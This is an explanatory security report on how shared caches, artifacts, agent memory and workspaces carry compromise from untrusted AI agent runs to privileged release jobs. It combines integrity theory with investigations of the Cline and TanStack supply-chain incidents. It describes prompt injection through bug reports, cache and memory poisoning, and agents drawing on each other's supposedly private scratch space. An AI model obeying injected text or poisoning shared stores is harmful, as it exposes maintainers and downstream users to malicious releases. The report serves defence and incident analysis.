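# How shared state carries compromise from untrusted agent runs to trusted ones

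## What agent runs share, and why it matters

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the steps of a task and carries them out by reading files, running commands or calling other services. Organisations give their agents and older automated jobs different permissions. A job that handles messages from strangers usually gets few permissions, and one that publishes software or handles private data gets many. This separation protects less when both jobs save files or notes in the same place, because whoever controls the job with fewer permissions can change what the other job loads.

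A software project might use an agent to label incoming bug reports, which anyone can file. The agent has no access to the password for publishing new versions, but a nightly job that builds and publishes the software does. To save time, both keep downloaded components in the same cache. An attacker who takes control of the agent through a bug report can put altered files in that cache. When the nightly job loads them, they run with access to the publishing password, even though the project's own source code is unchanged. The AI coding tool Cline had this arrangement, and Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, recounts that an attacker went on to publish an unauthorised version of the tool.

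### Runs and trust

A *run* is one execution of an agent or an automated job, from start to finish. Nightly builds and chat sessions with an assistant are both runs. The run is a useful unit because owners can set permissions separately for each one. For example, they can give the same model almost no permissions when it labels bug reports and many when it prepares a release.

A run is *untrusted* if someone the system's owner does not trust can influence its input or its code. Untrusted runs are exposed to attack, but presumably most end without incident. A run is *privileged* if it holds secrets, such as passwords and access keys, or can take consequential actions, such as publishing software.

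An agent run that reads a stranger's email and can also forward the owner's tax records is both untrusted and privileged, and an attacker can exploit it without any shared storage. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes such attacks using two terms from traditional security engineering. The attacker needs a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. A *shared store*, which is any place that one run can write to and another later reads from, can reconnect a source and a sink that were put in different runs to prevent these attacks.

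### Why an agent that reads public text is untrusted

The main worry with a conventional job is that a stranger's code will get into it, but an agent can be compromised just by reading text. *Prompt injection* is text in an agent's input that the agent wrongly follows as an instruction, and it can sit in a bug report, a web page or an email. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains the cause. Developers put their own instructions and outside material in one prompt, and the model predicts the next piece of text from all of it together. SQL injection is a similar weakness in databases, in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Engineers can fix it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. A language model has no such separation.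 Training and special markings make a model more likely to ignore instructions in the wrong place, but they don't guarantee that it will.

David C therefore recommends dropping a model's privileges to those of the party whose material it is processing, a rule that came out of an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, the bug-sorting agent should have no more privileges than the strangers who file the bugs. Those strangers cannot write on their own to a cache that a release job reads, so the agent should not be able to either. Write access to the cache is easy to overlook because it hardly looks like a permission.

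Models have become much harder to compromise through prompt injection. In December 2025, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* still predicted that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported in July 2026 that no attack succeeded against its new model Claude Opus 5 in tests across 129 browser scenarios. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attackers' success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent against Opus 5, down from 5.5 percent against Opus 4.8.

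These numbers are good, but a public bug tracker is still not safe input. A stranger can keep filing reports for weeks, and many owners run older or cheaper models. Attacks also change. OpenAI finds that the most effective ones now resemble the tricks fraudsters use on people, and that filters usually miss them. It concludes that designers should limit the damage a successful attack can do. *Under the hood*, GitHub's description of its own system for running agents, assumes in its threat model that an agent will try to read and write state that it should not.

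### GitHub Actions in brief

Much of the public evidence about shared build storage comes from GitHub Actions, the automation service of the code-hosting site GitHub. A project on GitHub keeps its files in a *repository*, and parallel versions of the files are called *branches*. The *default branch*, usually named "main", holds the version the project treats as current. Outsiders cannot change it, but they can make their own copy of the repository, called a *fork*, edit it, and open a *pull request* asking the project to accept the edits. They can also open an *issue*, which is a bug report or other message to the project.

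A *workflow* is an automated process that a project defines in a file in its repository. GitHub starts it when an *event* occurs, such as a new issue, a code change or a set time of day. The workflow consists of one or more jobs, each of which is a series of steps on a server. On GitHub's own servers, each workflow run gets a new virtual machine, so anything that passes from one run to the next has to go through storage outside the machine.

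The event that triggers a run also determines the run's branch context and access. According to GitHub's *Events that trigger workflows*, new issues, comments and scheduled times all start workflows on the default branch, so a stranger who opens an issue can start a run in the same branch context as the nightly build. GitHub is more careful with ordinary pull requests. It runs their workflows on a temporary merge of the proposed edits, and if the request comes from a fork, it withholds the project's secrets and gives the run read-only access to the repository.

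The `pull_request_target` event is an exception. Its workflows run on the default branch with the project's secrets so that the project can automatically label or comment on outsiders' pull requests. If such a workflow fetches and runs the outsider's code, that code typically gets everything the workflow has, including access to the default branch's cache. GitHub (2026) counts this event among the most commonly misused on the service.

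A project can limit what a workflow run can do by setting *job permissions* and restricting access to *secrets*. GitHub gives every run a short-lived token for accessing the repository, and the workflow's author can set job permissions to narrow what the token allows, for instance to reading only. Secrets are other credentials, such as the publishing password, that the owner stores with GitHub and the author passes to the jobs that need them. GitHub's *Secure use* recommends making the token read-only by default and granting more rights only to the jobs that require them. The owner can also require a reviewer to approve a job before it gets certain secrets. A project may do all of this properly and still be open to attack through the cache, because GitHub controls cache access with a different token.

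### Four kinds of shared store

A **build cache** holds files that one automated build saves so that later builds need not fetch or compute them again. The workflow's author specifies a folder to save and a *key* that labels the saved copy. Authors often derive part of the key from the file that lists the project's components, so that changing the list leads to a new copy. According to GitHub's *Dependency caching reference*, a later run looks for a copy with the same key on its own branch. If it finds no exact match, it tries partial matches, then repeats the search on the default branch. It puts whatever it finds into the folder. If there was no exact match, the run saves a new copy after the job succeeds.

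Each copy has a *scope*, the set of runs that may restore it. Runs on every branch can restore a copy from the default branch. Only re-runs of the same pull request can restore a copy that an ordinary pull request saved, so a stranger cannot use one to plant files for the nightly build. A run started from an issue is not isolated this way, because it runs on the default branch. According to GitHub's *Dependency caching*, the branch or tag determines which runs share a cache, regardless of workflow or job. Until June 2026, runs started by any event could both read and write the cache. Since then, according to GitHub's *Read-only Actions cache for untrusted triggers* (2026), runs that outsiders can start may only read the default branch's cache.

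GitHub deletes a cached copy after seven days without use, so a copy that runs keep using can last much longer than a week. A run that reads the cache restores the files unchanged. Build tools then commonly execute some of them, so content in a build cache mostly acts as code.

An *artifact* is an output file that one job saves for another job or a person to use, such as a finished program or a test log. Everything that a workflow calls during a run can write to that run's artifacts, according to GitHub's *Storing workflow data as artifacts*, and other jobs in the same workflow can read them. Separate workflows sometimes read them too. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, warns in its *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* about workflows that start when another one finishes. The earlier workflow may have run with few permissions on an outsider's pull request, while the later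 one has access to secrets and uses the earlier one's files without checking them.

Artifacts last 90 days by default. Owners can set the period from 1 to 90 days for public repositories and from 1 to 400 for private ones, according to GitHub's *Configuring the retention period for checks, workflow runs, commit statuses, artifacts*. Whether an artifact's content acts as code depends on the file. A later job may execute a finished program, whereas an agent investigating a failed test reads the log as text. A job that publishes a program from an artifact needs that artifact, whereas a job can always run without a cache and lose only time. OWASP advises release workflows to run without caches.

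**Persistent memory** consists of notes or records that an agent keeps between runs and retrieves later. The agent usually writes them itself, but it records things it has read, so a stranger can contribute content without any access to the store. A later run of the same agent, or of another agent that uses the same memory, reads the notes as text. Products have no common rule for when notes expire. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports a threat model from the security firm Forcepoint in which hidden text on a web page becomes a stored "fact" that the agent relies on weeks later in unrelated tasks. By then the user may have no reason to connect the odd behaviour with the page.

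A **workspace** is the set of files and folders an agent works in, including instruction files that it reads at the start of a run. Developers use these files to tell the agent how to build the project or which conventions to follow. People, programs and earlier agent runs may all be able to write to the workspace, and the next run executes the scripts and reads the instructions it finds there. On GitHub's own servers, the workspace disappears with the virtual machine. A server that the project runs itself may keep the files between runs, and GitHub warns that a stranger's code can permanently compromise such a server. Even within one workflow, a job can write to a shared folder that a later job processes. There is less evidence about instruction files in particular. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026), a blog essay, describes attackers who plant configuration files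 that agents load in session after session.

### Poisoned code and poisoned text

*Poisoning* means placing harmful content in a shared store so that a later run uses it. The effect depends a good deal on whether the later run executes the content or reads it.

Once a build tool executes a poisoned file, the code in it can do whatever the job can do, even if the job involves no language model. Using a better model in the run that reads the file therefore would not help. But code often has a correct version, and a builder who knows the genuine file's fingerprint (a short number computed from the file's contents) can detect any alteration.

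Poisoned text has to get past more obstacles, because a later run must retrieve it, the model must believe or obey it, and the agent must have a tool that can do harm. Success is therefore uncertain, and its likelihood depends on the model. But poisoned text is also harder to detect, because there is no official copy of an agent's memory to compare against, and a false note about a customer's address or a preferred supplier need not look like an instruction.

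An attack can also change form as it spreads. In the bug-report case, it starts as text that persuades an agent to act and continues as code in the cache. Better resistance to prompt injection makes that attack harder to start, but it doesn't protect the nightly job once the files are in the cache. A poisoned note can also lead an agent that can run commands to execute a program.

### What different kinds of evidence can establish

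Integrity models, which rank data and programs by how trustworthy their sources are, can show whether a set of rules keeps harmful content out, but not whether a real product follows those rules. Design documents can't show that either. They are the best source for what a platform is meant to allow, such as which events may write to a cache, but their writers are usually describing their own product, and the documents go out of date. For example, an attack from before June 2026 may have relied on cache access that GitHub no longer grants.

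Investigated attacks are the strongest proof that a whole route works against a real target, under the unpredictable conditions of a live system. They are a poor guide to how often such attacks happen, because victims do not always notice or publish them and the traces may vanish. A poisoned cache copy, for example, disappears after a week if no run uses it. Disclosures, in which researchers report a weakness to the owner before or instead of exploiting it, cover more systems. However, researchers choose where to look and often stop before the damaging step, so a disclosure can leave open whether the last part of the route would have worked and whether anyone else had found the weakness.

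Of these sources, only experiments can give a success rate under controlled conditions, and they also allow a fair comparison of two defences. But the rate is specific to the model, store and attack tested. A result on agent memory is weak evidence about a build cache, where an attack does not have to persuade a model. The fall from 5.5 to 2.0 percent between two Anthropic models also suggests that rates for poisoned text can quickly become outdated.

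## What security theory says about shared stores

Computer scientists studied how programs can affect each other through shared storage long before anyone built agents. The early work was mostly about secrets leaking.

### Lampson and the word "covert"

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program on private data and wants to be sure the program won't pass the data to the program's owner. The program could leak the data in many ways, such as writing it to a permanent file in the owner's directory, or to a temporary file that the owner reads before it disappears. It could hide a few bits in the bill for its services. It could also vary its load on the machine, so that another program running at the same time could read a message from the slowdowns.

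Lampson classed the files as storage channels and the bill as a legitimate channel, since the customer expects one. A *covert channel* is one "not intended for information transfer at all", such as the load on the machine.

In Lampson's classification, a build cache is a storage channel. Lampson gave storage channels only a few lines because an operating system can block them with fairly straightforward techniques. The main difficulty was identifying every kind of storage a system provides, and it still is, because storage such as a build cache is easy to overlook.

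Leaking and poisoning also move in different directions. A leak carries secrets from a protected program to someone who should not have them or, in the military systems that later took up the idea, from a high security level to a low one. When an attacker poisons a shared store, a less trusted run influences a more trusted one, and the attacker may not need to learn anything. Rules against leaks do not prevent this. The standard secrecy rules let a low-level program write to a high-level file because writing reveals nothing to the writer, so a system could enforce them perfectly and still load a stranger's files into its release build.

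Whether a shared store counts as a covert channel depends on the definition. The glossary of NIST, the US standards agency, defines an *overt channel* as a path designed for the authorised transfer of data. A build cache fits that definition well, since its purpose is to pass files between runs. But it also fits NIST's definition of a *covert storage channel*, which covers any feature that lets one party signal to another by writing to a place the other later reads, including ordinary files. Other definitions call a channel covert if it carries information against the system's policy, which settles the question only if the owner has a policy about which runs may influence which.

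Lampson's narrower sense is more useful here. "Covert" fits a store that nobody intended as a link between the runs. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes agents given a shared store that their instructions presented as private scratch space. Some agents used each other's results from it until the researchers made the stores actually private. The word does not fit a documented cache or memory service, where the transfer is in plain view but people overlooked its effect on trust.

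Whether cache poisoning is called a covert channel can have practical consequences. GitHub's *Security Architecture*, which describes the company's system for running agents, excludes covert channels from its threat model but includes attackers who abuse legitimate channels. Calling cache poisoning "covert" would therefore put a problem the designers had accepted as theirs out of scope.

### Biba's integrity levels

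Kenneth Biba of MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, took up the problem of sabotage in 1977 with a model of *integrity*, meaning protection from improper changes. The model gives every program and every piece of data a level. A program with a high level is one that people trust not to do damage, and data with a high level is data that would cause great damage if someone tampered with it. With runs as the programs and shared stores as the data, the strict version has three rules:

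- A run may read a store only if the store's level is at least as high as its own.
- A run may write to a store only if the store's level is no higher than its own.
- A run may start another run only if the other run's level is no higher than its own.

The writing rule stops an untrusted run from altering files that a release job depends on. The reading rule covers the case where the release job reads a file from a place that strangers can write to. The rule on starting runs covers cases like the one OWASP warns about, in which a workflow with few permissions triggers one with many.

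Under these rules, trust cannot rise along a chain of reads and writes. If a run reads store A and writes to store B, B's trust level is at most the run's, and the run's is at most A's. The same limits apply to each later read and write, however many runs are in the chain.

The drawback is that runs can read very little. Biba's more relaxed *low-water-mark* policy lets a run read anything, but the run's level falls to that of the least trusted thing it has read. From then on, it can write only to stores at or below its new level. A nightly build that starts at level 3 and loads a level 1 file drops to level 1 and stays there until it ends.

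In a further variant, the levels of stores can fall too. Under the rule given in a Purdue University lecture, a run that reads a store with a lower level drops to the store's level, and a store written to by a run with a lower level drops to the run's level. This doesn't prevent harmful writes, but it shows how far contamination could have spread. According to the lecture, a store's level then measures its quality rather than its importance.

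A build cache that feeds a release job is very important, but it is no more trustworthy than the least trusted run that can write to it. Attackers look for stores that important jobs rely on and untrusted runs can write to.

### Clark and Wilson's checked procedures

None of these policies lets data rise to a higher level of integrity, so most businesses could not run under them. A bank, for example, has to accept payment slips from the public and still keep reliable accounts. In 1987, David Clark and David Wilson described how commercial systems manage this. Important data may change only through certified procedures. Outside input may enter only through a procedure that either turns each possible input into valid data or rejects it. Clark and Wilson also wanted different people to certify and use a procedure, so that nobody could approve a loophole and then exploit it.

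For a build cache, such a procedure could compare each file's fingerprint with a list that the maintainers have approved. If the fingerprint is on the list, it doesn't matter who put the file there. Checking the file's name or size would not be enough, because an attacker's file could match both.

### The minimum rule

These ideas combine into a simple calculation. Let L be the level a run has on its own, judged by who can change its code and instructions. Let E be its effective level, which also takes account of everything it reads. Then:

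E(store) = the minimum of E(run) over all runs that can write to the store

E(run) = the minimum of L(run) and E(x) over every x that the run reads

An outside input, such as a bug report, has the trust level of the least trusted person who could have written it. If a run accepts only data that passes a check in Clark and Wilson's sense, that data has the trust level of the check.

When a run both reads and writes the same store, their levels depend on each other. They can be found by starting the runs at their own levels and the stores at the top level, then applying both lines repeatedly until nothing changes. This always ends because levels can only fall.

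Take an invented project that uses level 3 for things only its maintainers can influence, level 2 for things known contributors can influence, and level 1 for things anyone can. It has three runs and two stores:

- The triage run reads public bug reports and can save files to a build cache.
- The build run loads components from the cache, saves new ones there, and stores the finished program as an artifact.
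- The release run publishes the artifact.

Only maintainers can change the code and instructions of these three runs, so each run's own level is 3. An owner who checked only these levels would see nothing wrong.

The triage run reads reports at level 1, so its effective level is min(3, 1) = 1. Both the triage run and the build run can write to the cache, so the cache is at min(1, 3) = 1. The build run reads the cache and falls to min(3, 1) = 1. Only the build run writes the artifact, so the artifact is also at 1, and the release run falls to 1 when it reads the artifact. A stranger could therefore influence what the release run publishes, even though that run never reads a bug report or touches the cache.

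| | Own level | Original design | Triage run cannot write to the cache | Build run checks files from the cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triage run | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cache | – | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Build run | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Artifact | – | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Release run | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Removing one write is enough to bring the release run back to 3. The triage run can keep reading the cache, since reading from a higher level doesn't harm integrity. GitHub's June 2026 restriction on runs that outsiders can start removes this kind of write.

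Adding a check leaves the cache at level 1, but the build run uses only files whose fingerprints the maintainers have approved, so the run's level no longer falls. The list of fingerprints must itself be at level 3, because if the build run loaded it from the same cache, an attacker could replace it along with the files. Downloaded components have a known correct version to check against, but the finished program is new every night. A check just before release would therefore need something to compare the program with, such as a second copy that another run built without the cache.

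The calculation is deliberately pessimistic. It counts every run that can write to a store, whether or not it ever has, and it ignores timing. If the triage run poisons the cache just after the build has finished, that night's release is clean, but the bad file may still be there the next night. The calculation can also be too optimistic, because it covers only the stores that somebody listed. If the list omits the cache, the calculation gives the release run level 3, even though the triage run can compromise it through the cache.

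### What the rules cost

Strict rules would make the triage run nearly useless. At level 3 it could not read the public's bug reports. At level 1 it could read them but could not update anything the maintainers rely on, including their list of urgent bugs.

Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, tested a low-water-mark policy on tasks in a simulated workplace chat. They made the agents obey every injected instruction they read, as if every attack on the model had succeeded. Each of four models resisted all 735 injections with the policy on, and between 425 and 621 with it off. However, the policy blocked legitimate work. With it on, Claude Opus 4.7 completed 351 tasks instead of 523, and Opus 4.8 completed 312 instead of 557.

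When Zhou and colleagues did not force the agents to obey, all four models resisted all 105 attacks in the benchmark even without the policy. An owner could reasonably hesitate to give up a third or more of an agent's useful work to stop attacks that were already failing. Zhou and colleagues answer that attacks are improving, and that OpenAI's automated attacker consistently got past the defences of GPT-5.5. The case for the policy is strongest when a single successful attack would do great damage, as with a release job. Strict enforcement also reduced completed work in *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026), which keeps integrity labels on stored results. Completed work fell from 53.0 to 29.0 percent, mainly because legitimate tasks depend on outside data.

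### Why labels sink

An *integrity label* marks how far the sources of data or a run can be trusted. Under a minimum rule, a run takes the lowest label among the things it reads, so labels only go down. Biba recognised that a program could lock itself out of files it needed and would then have to be restarted. This is less serious for agents that work in short runs, because each new run starts again at its own level. But a shared store keeps its contents between runs. Once an untrusted run has written to it, every run that reads it drops to the lower level and saves its own results at that level, until most of the system has the lowest label.

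Language models make this worse. In an ordinary program, engineers can often trace which inputs affected which output, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers at Google, NVIDIA and several universities, explains that nobody can yet do this reliably for a language model. A system therefore has to assume that the model's output carries the labels of all its inputs. If an agent reads fifty internal documents and one email from a stranger, its summary is as untrusted as the email. Everything ends up with every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything, which the paper calls *label explosion*. *APPA* (2026), a design for controlling agents, combines trust labels by taking the minimum, so it has to deal with the same tendency.

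One remedy is to split the agent into a model that plans the work and a second model that reads untrusted data. The planner handles the second model's results without seeing their content, so the planner's label stays high. Willison proposed this pattern in 2023, and *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes it.

Owners can also split the store. If the triage run in the example had its own cache, the build run would stay at 3. Labeling individual entries does the same on a smaller scale. GitHub's system, for example, hides issues and comments from an agent if their authors fall below a set level of trust. But an agent that reads trusted and untrusted entries together still drops to the lowest level among them.

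### Why a language model is a poor checkpoint

The other way to keep levels from dropping is to add checks, which is much harder for text than for code. An agent's memory has no official copy to compare against, so a tempting substitute is to ask a language model whether a note looks safe.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues against relying on a model to decide which texts to accept. Nobody can state precisely which texts the model will accept, so nobody can prove that it enforces the intended policy. An attacker can also write text that fools both this model and the agent. Clark and Wilson required a procedure that handles every possible input correctly, and a language model cannot meet that requirement.

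A model's check can still be a useful filter. In GitHub's system, an AI agent examines another agent's proposed changes before a separate job carries them out, and the system also applies fixed limits and automatic filters. This should make attacks less likely to succeed, but a model seeing nothing wrong is not enough reason to raise a label. The minimum rule cannot reflect the improvement. In the example, the release run has level 1 whether an attack on the triage run would work one time in ten or one time in a million. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that estimate how much each input influenced an output, but that is still a research problem.

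Checks on text work best when they discard most of the text. Suppose the triage run is allowed to pass on nothing but a bug category, chosen from a list of five. A few lines of code can reject anything else, and a later run that sees only the category cannot receive a stranger's instructions. It can still receive the wrong category, so the owner should trust the result for sorting bugs but not for deciding what to publish. A digital signature on a longer note would show who signed it, but a maintainer's agent can sign a note that it copied from a stranger.

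## Attacks that were investigated afterwards

Two attacks on software projects in 2026 left enough public evidence for investigators to trace most of the route from an untrusted run to an unauthorised release. The first hit Cline, the AI coding tool, where the untrusted run was an agent that read bug reports. The second hit TanStack, a family of libraries for building websites, and began with an ordinary automated job that ran a stranger's code. TanStack's maintainers could identify the poisoned cache entry, whereas outsiders had to infer the poisoning in Cline's case from failed builds.

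### How a bug report could reach Cline's releases

Developers install Cline as an extension to a code editor such as VS Code or as a command-line program. On 21 December 2025 its maintainers added a workflow in which Anthropic's model Claude read each new issue and drafted a first response. Anyone with a GitHub account could start a run by opening an issue. The security researcher Adnan Khan (2026) found in *Clinejection* that a stranger could use the text of an issue to make the agent run code of their choosing.

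The maintainers had restricted this triage run. According to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026), the run's GitHub token could read the repository and write to issues but could not change the source code. Khan found that the only secret the run could reach directly was the key for Cline's Anthropic account. However, the agent could run commands on its server, and any code on that server could write to the project's build cache. Khan notes that a workflow had this access even if its author had never set up caching.

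The triage run used the default branch's cache, as does any run that starts from an issue. The nightly job that built and published test versions of Cline used the same cache, loading downloaded components from it at about 2 a.m. UTC. If the triage run saved altered components there, the nightly job would execute them with access to its publishing tokens.

Cline's job for publishing production releases did not read the cache, and a maintainer had to approve each release. But anyone who took the tokens from the nightly run could bypass that job and publish a production release, because the nightly tokens were as powerful as the production ones. The VS Code Marketplace and OpenVSX, the two main catalogues of editor extensions, tie a token to a publisher rather than to a single extension, and Cline published its nightly and production extensions under the same publisher. npm, the public registry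 for JavaScript packages, can restrict a token to one package, but Cline released the nightly and production versions of its command-line program as the same package.

Khan proposed a change at each stage. The triage agent should lose its ability to run commands and edit files, jobs with publishing secrets should stop using caches, and nightly versions should have their own package names and publisher. The last change would have limited the damage even if the first two had failed.

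### From the warning to the unauthorised release

Khan reported the weakness on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting channel and by email. Khan sent further messages on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February but received only a ticket number. On 9 February Khan published the details, and within 30 minutes Cline had removed the vulnerable workflows and begun replacing its credentials. Cline also removed the cache from the jobs that publish releases.

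The next day an anonymous person wrote to Khan, claiming to have working npm and OpenVSX credentials for Cline. Khan passed the message on, and Cline replied on 11 February that it had revoked all the old publishing tokens and had found no unauthorised release between 21 December and 9 February.

It was wrong about the tokens because staff had deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. They had checked their work on npm's organisation-wide page, which showed no active tokens, but the exposed token did not appear there.

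On 17 February, at 3:26 a.m. Pacific time, someone used this token to publish version 2.3.0 of the command-line program. The only change from the previous version was an added step that installed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, on the user's computer. The security firm StepSecurity detected the release 14 minutes later, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked the bad one as deprecated at 11:30, so the unauthorised release was the current version for about eight hours. Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* reports that StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time and that Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

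Assessments of how serious this was differ. Cline says that the release delivered no malicious code and never affected the editor extensions. Endor Labs' *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw* also rates the overall impact as low. The security researcher Michael Bargury objected to the low severity rating in Cline's advisory. The two sides are judging different things, the harm done and the harm that was possible. The harm done was probably small because OpenClaw is a legitimate program, but the attacker chose what to install and could have used the same token to put a password stealer on the same computers.

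### How much of the attacker's route is proven

Two facts about the Cline attack are well established. The vulnerability existed from 21 December to 9 February, and on 17 February somebody had a token that the nightly job used. The evidence about what happened in between is weaker.

Khan tested the first step, in which the agent follows instructions in a stranger's issue, on a copy of Cline's repository. Claude Opus 4.5 complied every time. Khan did not attack Cline's own repository, so these tests cannot show how anybody else got the token.

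The best evidence of cache poisoning comes from Cline's public build records. Several nightly runs failed between 31 January and 3 February. The cached copy they loaded seemed to lack the expected components, yet it changed how a standard clean-up step behaved at the end of the job. Khan says this step almost never fails in normal use, and recognised the pattern as a known trace of a cache-poisoning demonstration Khan had published earlier. It therefore looks as if someone poisoned the cache. Khan called the triage agent the most obvious way in, but wrote that the entry point was unclear.

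In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) found stronger evidence about the entry point by recovering a deleted issue from a public archive of GitHub activity. The issue contained instructions aimed at the triage agent. An unknown account opened it on Cline's repository on 28 January and closed it about five minutes later. The account opened and closed further test issues until 31 January.

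The issue appeared 12 days before Khan's article, so the attacker can't have been acting on the article. Bargury thinks the attacker found the method in Khan's January tests, which Khan had run in a publicly visible copy of the repository. The account that opened the issue had been probing a test repository of the software company New Relic the day before. Bargury concludes from this, and from the harmless addition to the release, that the attacker was probably a researcher looking for bugs rather than a criminal.

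The recovered issue shows that someone attempted the attack, but not that it succeeded. Bargury could not recover the code that the attacker wanted the agent to run. The reconstruction also has no log of the agent following the instructions, no record of the triage run writing to the cache, and no direct proof that the person who wrote the issue published version 2.3.0. Still, the timing fits a successful attack well. The test issues ended on the day the odd nightly failures began, and the claim to hold valid credentials came ten days later. The model had also followed such instructions in all of Khan's tests, so the triage agent is the likely entry point. There may have been others, because Cline removed automated reviewers of pull requests along with the issue workflow.

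Cline's post-mortem gives the same account as Khan of the weakness, the shared cache and the missed warning. It explains what an attacker "could" have done through the cache and then describes an unauthorised party with a compromised token, but it doesn't say that the first led to the second. Many later accounts are less cautious. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026), for example, states as fact that the unknown actor exploited the flaw Khan had disclosed.

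Khan and Cline also disagreed about the safeguards. In its first reply to Khan, Cline said the approval rule for production releases had reduced the exposure. Khan's point about the tokens is more convincing, because a week later someone published a production version by hand without triggering the approval rule.

### TanStack's stranger with a pull request

On 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm in about six minutes. TanStack's *Postmortem* (2026), which Tanner Linsley wrote the same day, traces them to a pull request. The attacker had signed the malicious change with an invented identity, "claude", and no AI agent took part in the initial break-in.

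TanStack had a workflow that measured how much a pull request would add to the size of its packages. The workflow built the proposed version, which meant running the outsider's code. It used the `pull_request_target` event, so it ran in the default branch's context. TanStack's ordinary checks on the pull request were waiting for a maintainer's approval, which never came. But GitHub does not require that approval for `pull_request_target`, so the size workflow started automatically.

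| Time on 11 May (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:11 | The attacker adds malicious code to an open pull request, and the measuring run executes it |
| 11:29 | A poisoned entry of 1.1 GB enters the default branch's cache |
| 11:31 | The attacker removes all changes from the pull request and closes it |
| 19:15 | A maintainer accepts an unrelated fix, which starts a release run that loads the poisoned entry |
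| 19:16 | A second accepted change starts another release run, which loads the same entry |
| 19:20 | The first malicious versions appear on npm |
| 19:26 | A second malicious version of each package appears |
| About 19:50 | Outside researchers report the attack publicly |
| 21:30 | TanStack has identified the route and deleted the cache entries of all its repositories |

### Why read-only permission did not protect the cache

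The measuring workflow's author recognized that running outsiders' code was dangerous. One job ran the code with read-only permission, and a second job posted the result as a comment. A note in the workflow file described the first job as untrusted.

But the read-only setting applies only to the job's repository token. At the end of a job, GitHub's caching step saves files with a different token, which belongs to the software running the job. So the measuring job could save more than a gigabyte of files for the release job to load and execute, even though it could not change TanStack's source code.

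Cline's triage job had the same gap, even though its token had narrow permissions. GitHub did not restrict such writes until June. TanStack pointed out in its post-mortem that Khan had documented this kind of attack in 2024.

### Why the poisoned files outlasted the pull request

The malicious code was in the open pull request for only about 20 minutes. A maintainer who looked at noon would have found the request closed and empty.

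Reverting the request did not remove the cache entry, because the entry belonged to the default branch. It could have stayed there unused for a week, or less if the cache ran out of space. The attacker had saved it under the label that the next release run would look up.

After that, the attacker only had to wait. The cache entry went unused for nearly eight hours, until a maintainer accepted a change that started a release. That change was legitimate, so reviewing it more carefully would not have revealed anything. To remove the danger before then, someone would have had to know about the entry and delete it. That is why TanStack emptied the caches of all its repositories during the clean-up, as well as repairing the workflow.

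### Valid provenance on malicious packages

TanStack used *trusted publishing*, in which npm accepts a short-lived token that GitHub issues to a particular workflow while it runs, so there was no long-lived npm password for an attacker to steal. This would have prevented Cline's mistake with its leftover token, and Cline reported after its incident that its npm publishing now supported the same method. Trusted publishing does not help when the run itself executes poisoned files.

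Both of TanStack's release runs failed their tests and skipped the step that normally publishes the packages. But the malicious code was already running on the same servers, and it obtained the identity token and sent its own packages to npm directly. The registry could verify that the token came from TanStack's release workflow, but it did not check which step was using it. TanStack's post-mortem identifies this as a weakness, since any code that runs in such a workflow can publish.

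The packages also carried valid *provenance*, here a signed record of which repository, workflow and run a package came from. *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back* (Kurmi, 2026) describes this as the first documented case of an npm worm, a self-spreading program, producing malicious packages with valid provenance. The malicious code used the run's identity to get the records signed, and the records named TanStack's real repository, its default branch and its unaltered release workflow. Kurmi explains that provenance shows which pipeline produced a package, but not whether the pipeline was behaving as intended. The records did not show that the run had loaded files written by a stranger.

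The unauthorised Cline release was easier to spot. StepSecurity found that it had no provenance and that a user account had published it by hand, whereas legitimate releases came from an automated pipeline with provenance. Requiring valid provenance would have blocked Cline's version 2.3.0 but not TanStack's malicious packages. In August 2026, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) reported ten malicious versions of another package, all with valid provenance.

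### How outsiders found the TanStack attack

TanStack had no alarm for unexpected releases and learned of the attack from outsiders. Its post-mortem names two different discoverers, and the GitHub thread, which the site traeai reproduces as *TanStack NPM Packages Compromised*, shows what each did. Ashish Kurmi of StepSecurity opened the thread. A researcher with the username carlini replied with a detailed analysis and had already warned npm a few minutes before Kurmi's post.

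The post-mortem says that detection took 20 minutes, but its timeline puts the public report about half an hour after the first malicious versions and 24 minutes after the second set. Either figure is fast, and TanStack admits that luck played a part, because the malicious code broke the project's tests and made the attack conspicuous. TanStack thinks a more careful attacker could have kept publishing unnoticed for hours longer.

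Removing the packages took longer than finding them. TanStack began marking the versions as deprecated at around 21:00, but a deprecated package can still be installed. npm does not let maintainers withdraw a version that other packages depend on. Nearly all of the affected versions had such dependents, so TanStack had to wait for npm's staff to remove the files.

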